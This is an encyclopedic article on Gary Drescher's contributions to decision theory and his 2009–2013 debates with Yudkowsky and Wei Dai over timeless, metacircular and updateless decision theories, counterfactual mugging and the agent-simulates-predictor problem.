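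Vladimir Nesov, a contributor to LessWrong, later devised a simpler problem called counterfactual mugging. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks you for $100. If it lands heads, you receive $10,000, but only if the predictor has worked out that you would have paid after tails. The predictor truthfully tells you that the coin landed tails, so paying now gets you nothing. Before the toss, however, being someone who would pay had an expected value of $4,950 (½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100), compared with zero for someone who would refuse.

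Drescher compared the two problems in a comment on the computer engineer Wei Dai's 2009 post *Towards a New Decision Theory*. In both, he wrote, an agent should give up a small sum for the sake of a larger one that depended on a random event going differently, even though the agent knows that it did not. He and Nesov both based this decision on the original probabilities of the toss, and Drescher recommended doing so in general, even in everyday cases. He thought Nesov's version was clearer and more dramatic because it needs only one simulation and the agent learns the result of the toss directly.

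Drescher also noted that paying is easier to justify if the coin is a quantum one and Everett is right, because both results then occur and your counterpart in the other branch receives $10,000. With an ordinary coin, no such person exists, and the only reason to pay is that you would have wanted to plan on it before the toss. Anyone who sides with Schwarz about the visible million will then refuse to pay.

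### From the Prisoner's Dilemma to ethics

Drescher next turns to the Prisoner's Dilemma, which has no super-predictor. Penguin Random House's summary of the book describes the dilemma as "arguably reducible to Newcomb's Problem". Lewis had argued long before, in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, that the dilemma is two Newcomb problems side by side, one for each prisoner, though he considered defection rational. Woodward (2006) rejects the equivalence, including the side-by-side version, in *Why Prisoners' Dilemma is Not a Newcomb Problem*.

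Drescher assumes that both players reason well enough to find the choice that maximises their own expected payoff, and that each knows this about the other. You can predict another competent person's answer to a sum by doing the sum yourself. In the same way, Drescher argues, the other player would reach the same conclusion as you about whether to cooperate or defect. You will therefore both get $99 or both get $1, so he concludes that you should cooperate for the sake of what the other player would then do, although you cannot cause them to do it.

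Wei Dai thought Drescher had missed an important difference between Newcomb's problem and the Prisoner's Dilemma, and called this a fatal flaw. The predictor in Newcomb's problem has no stake in your choice, and we can stipulate that it sees through any pretence. The other player in a Prisoner's Dilemma gains by persuading you that your choices match and then defecting. Checking whether they really match may take more effort than cooperation is worth. Yudkowsky agreed that the incentives differ. He suggested that deciding to search for a way to defect could itself count as defecting, or as defecting with some probability. If both players reason alike, a player who starts looking for a loophole should expect the other to look for one too. This answers Dai in Drescher's idealised case, where each player knows how the other reasons, but it helps much less when the other player is a stranger.

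The argument becomes ethical when Drescher drops the requirement that the two players help each other. In real life, the person you help is often not the person who helps you, but your decision to help one person may mirror a third person's decision to help you. Drescher thinks you can then have reason to help even if your benefactor will never hear of it, and even if you already know that they have helped you. He compares this last case to transparent boxes, where you also act for the sake of something you can see you already have. Anyone who would take both transparent boxes will therefore reject this part of his ethics.

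The result resembles the Golden Rule, treating others as you would like them to treat you, and Kant's categorical imperative, acting only on principles that you could want everyone to follow. As Clark notes, Drescher, unlike Kant, assumes nothing beyond the physical universe and goal-seeking machines. You may accept a net loss to your own interests, but your reason still comes from your own goals, because of what others would do if you acted this way.

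In the talk, Drescher admitted that his argument assumes people who are perfectly rational and know that the others are too. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called this assumption "superrationality". Drescher hoped that a weaker subjunctive relation would be enough for ordinary people, but he knew of no entirely satisfactory treatment.

With Drescher's own payoffs, the arithmetic favors cooperating as long as the other player is just over one percentage point more likely to cooperate if you do than if you defect. The threshold is this low because cooperating costs very little in his example. If mutual cooperation paid $2 each, mutual defection paid $1 each, and a lone defector got $3 while the other player got nothing, the gap would have to be more than 50 percentage points. It is harder to show that any such gap exists between real people who reason badly and differently.

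Schwarz explains cooperation without Drescher's theory. Evolution could have produced agents who follow CDT and care about one another. Suppose you face Drescher's payoffs and value the other player's dollars as much as your own. If the other player cooperates, cooperating is worth 198 to you and defecting 100. If they defect, cooperating is worth 100 and defecting 2. Cooperating is the dominant choice, so you don't have to consider whether the other player reasons the same way. This is a more plausible account of why people help each other, but it gives people who don't already care no reason to help, and Drescher wanted to find one.

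Yudkowsky, who otherwise admired the book, thought after long conversations with Drescher that he was trying to get far too much "ought" out of decision theory, as if it could yield morality itself. One difficulty is that, on Drescher's argument, a powerful person who is certain never to need help has little reason to help the helpless. Drescher's policy of using the original probabilities might extend the argument to such people, since they too could have been born weak, but only if they accept the reasoning behind counterfactual mugging. Drescher's wording in the talk is more cautious than Yudkowsky's description suggests. He claims a rationale for helping others "under some circumstances" and does not say that it covers all of ethics.

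### Reception

Daniel Dennett called the book "a breathtakingly original assault on all the Big Issues" on its jacket. He presented Drescher as a brilliant outsider who could jolt philosophers out of their ruts. Dennett knew Drescher from Tufts. Clark disclosed that Drescher had spoken at an event at the Center for Naturalism's invitation and considered himself an ally of naturalism.

Academic philosophers largely ignored the book. Wei Dai found few reviews and almost no citations in Google Scholar, and he was worried that no defender of EDT or CDT had tried to rebut Drescher. The argument about choice was hard for them to engage with because it relied on a relation that Drescher had not formally defined. Clark had also suspected that specialists would distrust an author who wrote about so many fields at once.

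## Drescher's exchanges with LessWrong and the Singularity Institute

Drescher began commenting on LessWrong in August 2009, while its contributors were working out two new decision theories. Both recommend taking one box in Newcomb's problem, as he did, but on a more formal basis. Drescher wrote that formalism was not his forte and that he was encouraged to find people making progress on the same problems from a compatible point of view. Over the next nine months he proposed a theory of his own and devised two problems that the new theories could not handle.

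### Timeless decision theory

Yudkowsky, who worked at the Singularity Institute, outlined timeless decision theory (TDT) on 19 August 2009 in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*. He starts with two calculators, one on Mars and one on Venus, that will both compute 123 × 456. Suppose you have inspected both machines completely but have not done the multiplication yourself. If you then learn that the Mars calculator shows 56,088, you will expect the same number on Venus, although neither machine affects the other.

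The standard theory of causal graphs, in which arrows run from causes to effects, has trouble explaining this. If two things in such a graph do not affect each other, they can be correlated only through a common cause that you have not observed, but here you have observed every physical cause. Yudkowsky therefore added a node for the unknown answer to the multiplication, with an arrow to each calculator.

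He treated choices the same way. Your decision is the output of a computation, and a predictor who simulates you runs that computation too. Under TDT, you judge an act A by supposing that the computation outputs A wherever anyone runs it:

value(A) = sum over outcomes O of U(O) × P(O, if this computation were to output A)

U(O) is how much you value the outcome. To work out what would happen if the output were A, you cut the arrows leading into the output, set it to A, and recalculate everything that depends on it. The predictor's simulation and the contents of the opaque box both depend on the output, so you should take one box.

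A reader asked whether TDT also covers Drescher's example of raising a hand to make something true of the universe a billion years ago. Yudkowsky said it does, and that Drescher was the only other person he knew of who was "reductionist enough" to see that you can control a fixed mathematical function if you are part of it. Drescher preferred to say that we have a choice about the function's output, because "control" suggests causation.

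Drescher admired the outline but wondered whether Yudkowsky had assumed the answer he ought to derive. A two-boxer can accept that the simulation in fact matches your choice and still deny that it would have matched if you had chosen differently. The arrow from your computation to the simulation rules out that denial by assumption. Drescher thought the missing derivation would matter more when two agents are only roughly similar, because it is then unclear whether changing one agent's output should change the other's.

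### Metacircular decision theory

In the same comment, Drescher proposed an alternative, metacircular decision theory (MCDT). He began with a puzzle about any agent that reasons about its own options. Suppose it can choose among several actions, where action 6 is worth 6, action 7 is worth 7, and no action is worth more than 7. It has already worked out the value of action 7 and now considers action 6:

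1. Suppose I choose action 6.
2. I always choose an action of the highest value.
3. Action 7 is worth 7.
4. So action 6 must be worth at least 7.

But action 6 is worth 6. The agent will not choose action 6, so supposing that it does leads to a contradiction. To avoid the contradiction, the agent must set aside one of the facts it knows. If it sets aside the fact that it maximises value, it can conclude that action 6 is worth 6. If it sets aside the value of action 6 instead, it can conclude that the action is worth at least 7.

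Drescher argued that decision theories differ in which facts they let an agent hold fixed when considering a possible action. Under causal decision theory, the agent holds fixed physical law and all facts about the past and present, except those about its own decision-making state. Evidential decision theory doesn't specify which facts to hold fixed. If the agent also holds facts about the future fixed, it becomes a fatalist and sees no point in choosing.

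Under MCDT, the agent chooses which facts to set aside. It works out what it would do under each selection and prefers the selection that leads to the best outcome. It then reconsiders that choice in the same way until the choice stops changing. Drescher soon added a check for consistency with everything the agent knows. Without this check, the agent could ignore the value of action 6, conclude that the action is worth at least 7, and settle on it.

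In Newcomb's problem, the agent could hold fixed its functional equivalence to the simulation and set aside what they both choose. It would then take one box and expect a million dollars. If it instead held the simulation's choice fixed and set aside the equivalence, it would take both boxes and do worse. MCDT therefore favours holding the equivalence fixed.

Yudkowsky replied in a post, *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*. He wrote that TDT avoids the contradiction about action 6 because cutting the arrows into the output prevents any inference from the choice back to the values that led to it. He responded to the charge of assuming the answer by arguing that the correlation itself requires the extra node. You can know your own source code and the predictor's, find no physical cause that accounts for the match, and still expect your choice and the prediction to agree.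 This is a good argument for including the node, but it is less likely to persuade a two-boxer, who can accept the correlation and still hold that a rational agent should consider only physical effects.

Yudkowsky's objection to MCDT was more damaging. An agent needs some way to judge which selection of facts leads to the best outcome, which already requires a decision theory. Suppose an agent that follows CDT adopts MCDT at 7 a.m. If a predictor will examine it at 8 a.m., the agent can see that becoming a one-boxer now would cause the predictor to fill the box. If the predictor examined it at 6 a.m., nothing the agent does now can affect the contents. The agent would therefore settle on TDT for predictions caused by its code after 7 a.m. and CDT for earlier ones. It could reconsider this odd mixture indefinitely without finding a reason to change it. Yudkowsky concluded that MCDT was so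 far only a test of whether an agent using a decision theory would choose to keep it, not a complete theory.

Drescher accepted this. He called TDT more promising than any other decision theory he knew of, "including my own efforts, past and pending", and MCDT "hastily specified and too simpleminded to be correct". But he wanted to compare theories by the kind of "if" they use. He pointed out that people are not built to follow TDT, so they need a reason to adopt it, even when a predictor took its snapshot of them before they were persuaded.

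He also suggested a different way to describe TDT. In Yudkowsky's version, you think of yourself as an abstract computation and ask what follows from its output. Drescher preferred to think of himself as one physical person and ask what else would be true if he acted in a certain way. In a Prisoner's Dilemma between the two men, they might reason the same way, but Drescher would want points for Gary and Yudkowsky would want points for Eliezer. Because the shared computation is neutral between them, Drescher did not want to identify with it. Instead, he would conclude that if he cooperated, Yudkowsky would too. He believed that the two descriptions lead to the same decisions.

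Drescher and Yudkowsky had a smaller disagreement about a case like the chewing-gum example, in which a gene causes both cancer and a taste for cigarettes. Yudkowsky argued that once you notice your taste for cigarettes, you already know you have the gene, so you learn nothing more from smoking. Drescher replied that people without the gene might also want to smoke, only less strongly. You could then know exactly how much you want a cigarette without knowing whether the gene is responsible. This objection weakens Yudkowsky's explanation but not his advice, because TDT cuts the link from the choice back to the gene anyway.

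In October 2009, Drescher gave his talk on choice machines at the Singularity Summit, the Institute's annual conference. In his main comments on LessWrong, he discusses decision theory in general and gives no view on the risks of advanced AI. He mentions building AI systems only briefly there, for instance when he notes that anyone who builds a system to follow TDT first needs to be persuaded that doing so is for the best.

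### A digit of pi

Drescher returned to TDT and asked Yudkowsky what it means for one computation to depend on another. Yudkowsky answered that computation D depends on computation C if, given what you currently know, supposing different outputs for C lets you infer something new about D's output. Drescher replied with a counterexample and, at Yudkowsky's suggestion, posted it in February 2010 as *A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)*.

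The example complicates the transparent-boxes problem. An infallible predictor works out whether you would take only the large box if you saw a million dollars in it. It also picks a very distant digit of pi and computes whether that digit is zero. You know which digit it picked but cannot compute it, so you give zero a probability of 0.1. The predictor puts the million dollars in the large box if either you would take that box alone or the digit is zero, but not both.

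You see the million, so exactly one of the two conditions must hold. This means the digit is not zero if you take one box, and is zero if you take both. Since each choice lets you infer something about the digit, the digit depends on your decision by Yudkowsky's definition. So when you use TDT to consider taking both boxes, you must change the digit along with the prediction. The two changes cancel out, the million stays in the box, and taking both appears to earn $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000.

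But nobody can choose a digit of pi. The next table shows what each plan earns for someone who takes both boxes whenever the large one is empty.

| If you see the million | Digit is not zero (probability 0.9) | Digit is zero (probability 0.1) | Expected amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the large box alone | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $900,100 |
| Take both | $1,000 | $1,001,000 | $101,000 |

One-boxers find the million nine times out of ten, and two-boxers one time in ten. A philosopher who takes both boxes in the ordinary transparent-boxes problem will see nothing wrong with taking both here. Yudkowsky, who agreed with Drescher about the ordinary problem, considered it a defect in the theory because an irrelevant digit had reversed its advice.

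Yudkowsky acknowledged that this part of TDT was unfinished and suggested two repairs. One was to work out which mathematical facts make others true, so that an agent could calculate what would follow if a mathematical fact were different. Drescher was not sure this idea was coherent. He also asked why an agent with such a method shouldn't apply it directly to the whole decision and ask whether taking one box would make the million be there.

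Yudkowsky preferred the other repair, which separates what you learn by mathematical reasoning from what you learn by observation. You know only from seeing the money that exactly one of the two conditions holds, so the graph should show the prediction and the digit as separate causes of the box's contents. Supposing a different choice then changes the contents but not the digit.

Drescher doubted that anyone could draw this distinction between reasoning and observation. Suppose a theorem-proving program reports that a conjecture is true. If reading the report counts as observation, TDT would have to ignore the result and would make even worse mistakes. If it counts as reasoning, a predictor could simulate the universe, derive that the box contains a million dollars, and tell you so while your eyes are shut. You would then know about the money through mathematics, and the original problem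 would return.

Yudkowsky refined the rule. Once anyone has computed your decision and the result has affected something physical, you should treat whatever you learn from it as an effect of both your decision and other causes. In his example, Omega, LessWrong's usual name for a superhuman predictor, tells you that you and another player will make the same choice in a Prisoner's Dilemma. The other player turns out to be a piece of paper with "Defect" written on it. Cooperating would not change what is on the paper, so you should defect. Yudkowsky noted that without a rule like this, your decision would seem to influence the weather. If you learn that exactly one of "I will cooperate" and "it is raining" is true, you can infer the weather from your choice, but you can't stop the rain by cooperating.

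He admitted that the rule looked somewhat ad hoc. Drescher also found it circular, because the arrows were supposed to define what depends on your decision, but you have to know that before you can draw them. He agreed that the digit should stay fixed when you imagine a different choice, but argued that explaining why means solving the general problem that MCDT had been meant to solve.

The two men also disagreed about a harder case. You must pick red or green, and you learn that a simulation of you, given the same information, picked the wrong colour and was shot. Whichever colour you choose, you can infer that the other was better. Yudkowsky called the problem unsolvable. Drescher replied that the colours are equally good on the information you have, so you should toss a coin and stop thinking about it.

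### The same worry about UDT

Wei Dai's updateless decision theory (UDT) seemed to avoid some of these difficulties. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, he represents the world as a computer program that calls the agent's decision procedure, S, as a subroutine. The agent looks for every place the program calls S with the agent's present input. It then uses its original probabilities to choose the output that makes the whole program run the way it likes best.

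In Drescher's puzzle about the two actions, Dai's agent would replace S with an instruction to return action 6. It would then run the program and read off the value 6. It never has to infer that a maximiser must have had a good reason to choose action 6. Yudkowsky objected that no real agent can run the whole universe as a program, so it still needs rules about which inferences to allow.

Dai also wrote a program for the digit-of-pi problem. It calls S twice, once for the predictor's simulation and once for the agent's actual choice, so changing S changes both, and UDT recommends taking one box. Drescher called this elegant but thought the important step came earlier, when Dai decided how to write the program. He wrote another version in which the predictor examines a fixed procedure, S1, that happens to be identical to S. Changing S then doesn't change the prediction, and UDT recommends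 taking both boxes. Both programs describe the same events, and people would write whichever one recommends the choice they already favor.

Drescher agreed that Dai's version was the right one, but said that someone still had to explain why. Two procedures can run on different hardware, use different algorithms and give different answers to some questions, yet agree on the question at hand. UDT needs a principle for when to treat them as one procedure. Without one, the programmer has already settled what the theory was supposed to settle. Drescher had made the same objection to TDT in his first comment on it, and I think it is his most important criticism of either theory.

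### Agent simulates predictor

In April 2010, Drescher posed the "agent simulates predictor" (ASP) problem on a small decision theory mailing list. It is a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent has more computing power than the predictor. The agent follows UDT and can fully simulate the predictor. The predictor cannot simulate the agent, so it reasons from what it knows about the agent's decision theory and abilities.

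The agent runs this simulation and learns what the predictor did. It now assigns the prediction a probability of 1 whatever it supposes about its own choice, so it no longer treats the prediction as dependent on that choice. It takes both boxes for the extra $1,000. The predictor can work this out without a detailed simulation, because it knows how a UDT agent with this much computing power will reason. The predictor therefore leaves the opaque box empty, and the agent gets $1,000. A weaker agent that could not simulate the predictor might still treat the prediction as dependent on its choice, take one box and get $1,000,000.

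Drescher credited Dai and others, who had already discussed Prisoner's Dilemmas with the same difficulty. In August 2009, Dai described two similar players who move in turn, the second with enough computing power to simulate the first. Once the second player has computed the first player's move, no uncertainty remains, and therefore no correlation, so the second player defects. The first player expects this and defects too, and both do badly.

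Cases like these conflict with a principle behind Yudkowsky's theory, that more knowledge or computing power should never harm a rational agent. He argued that an agent can always use less of what it has. Dai answered that this may not help, because similar opponents might also decide to think less, and an opponent who can't check how much the agent has thought may not trust it. Other readers pointed out that working out the other player's move is an advantage in rock-paper-scissors.

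One reply to ASP was that the predictor might as well be a rock, because its prediction does not depend on the agent's decision. Drescher agreed that it does not, in UDT's sense of "depend". But he was asking whether this is the right sense for making decisions, and he argued that "the fact that UDT itself says so is insufficient reason to agree".

Another member of the mailing list published ASP on LessWrong in 2011, with Drescher's permission, and recast it in terms of mathematical proofs. In this version, the predictor looks for a proof of what the agent will do, while the agent can search through much longer proofs. Some readers thought the problem was unfair. To predict the agent, the predictor has to assume that the agent's reasoning is consistent, but the agent could not make the same assumption about the predictor without both becoming inconsistent. Others argued that a fair predictor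 should respond only to what an agent would do in each situation, not to the theory behind its choices.

The fairness objection is weaker than it looks, because the predictor in ASP uses the agent's theory only as evidence about what the agent will choose, much as people predict a friend's decision from how the friend thinks. It would reward any agent that it could tell was going to take only one box.

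An obvious remedy is for the agent to settle on a policy before it simulates the predictor. If it decides early that it will take one box whatever it later computes, the predictor can work this out and fill the box. But it is hard to say how early the agent should decide. If it thinks too little first, it may not understand the situation well enough to pick a good policy, and if it thinks too much, it will already know the prediction. An agent following UDT does not update on what it observes, but judging from ASP, an agent may sometimes also need to disregard what it has worked out.

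### Drescher's later views and influence

According to Dai, Drescher told him that he had come to think both of his own theories, the approach in *Good and Real* and MCDT, were inadequate. Dai also reported that Drescher was starting again from a fresh perspective. Dai's impression was that Drescher found UDT more promising but was not sure it was the right approach either.

Drescher objected to disposition-based decision theory, developed by a philosopher named Fisher, under which you should act on the disposition that it was best to have at some critical point. He argued that a predictor could take its snapshot before you were born, or even before humans evolved. Fisher's critical point would then come too late to justify taking one box, yet one-boxers could still expect to do better. A LessWrong contributor later used this case to argue for TDT and UDT over Fisher's theory, and another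 replied that Fisher could move the critical point back.

In 2013 Drescher raised another counterexample while commenting on a new way for a system to assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities. Suppose a statement G is true exactly when the system gives G a probability below 0.1, and the system gives it exactly 0.1. An agent can choose A, which pays 10 if G is false and nothing if G is true, or B, which always pays 5. A pays off with probability 0.9, so it should be worth 9.

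But if the agent is certain that it will choose B, the probability of G given that it chooses A has almost no effect on its other beliefs, and can be above 0.5 without making them incoherent. If that probability is above 0.5, A seems to be worth less than 5, so the agent chooses B, as it expected. Drescher concluded that, unless he had overlooked something, coherence was not enough to determine which probabilities a UDT agent should use.
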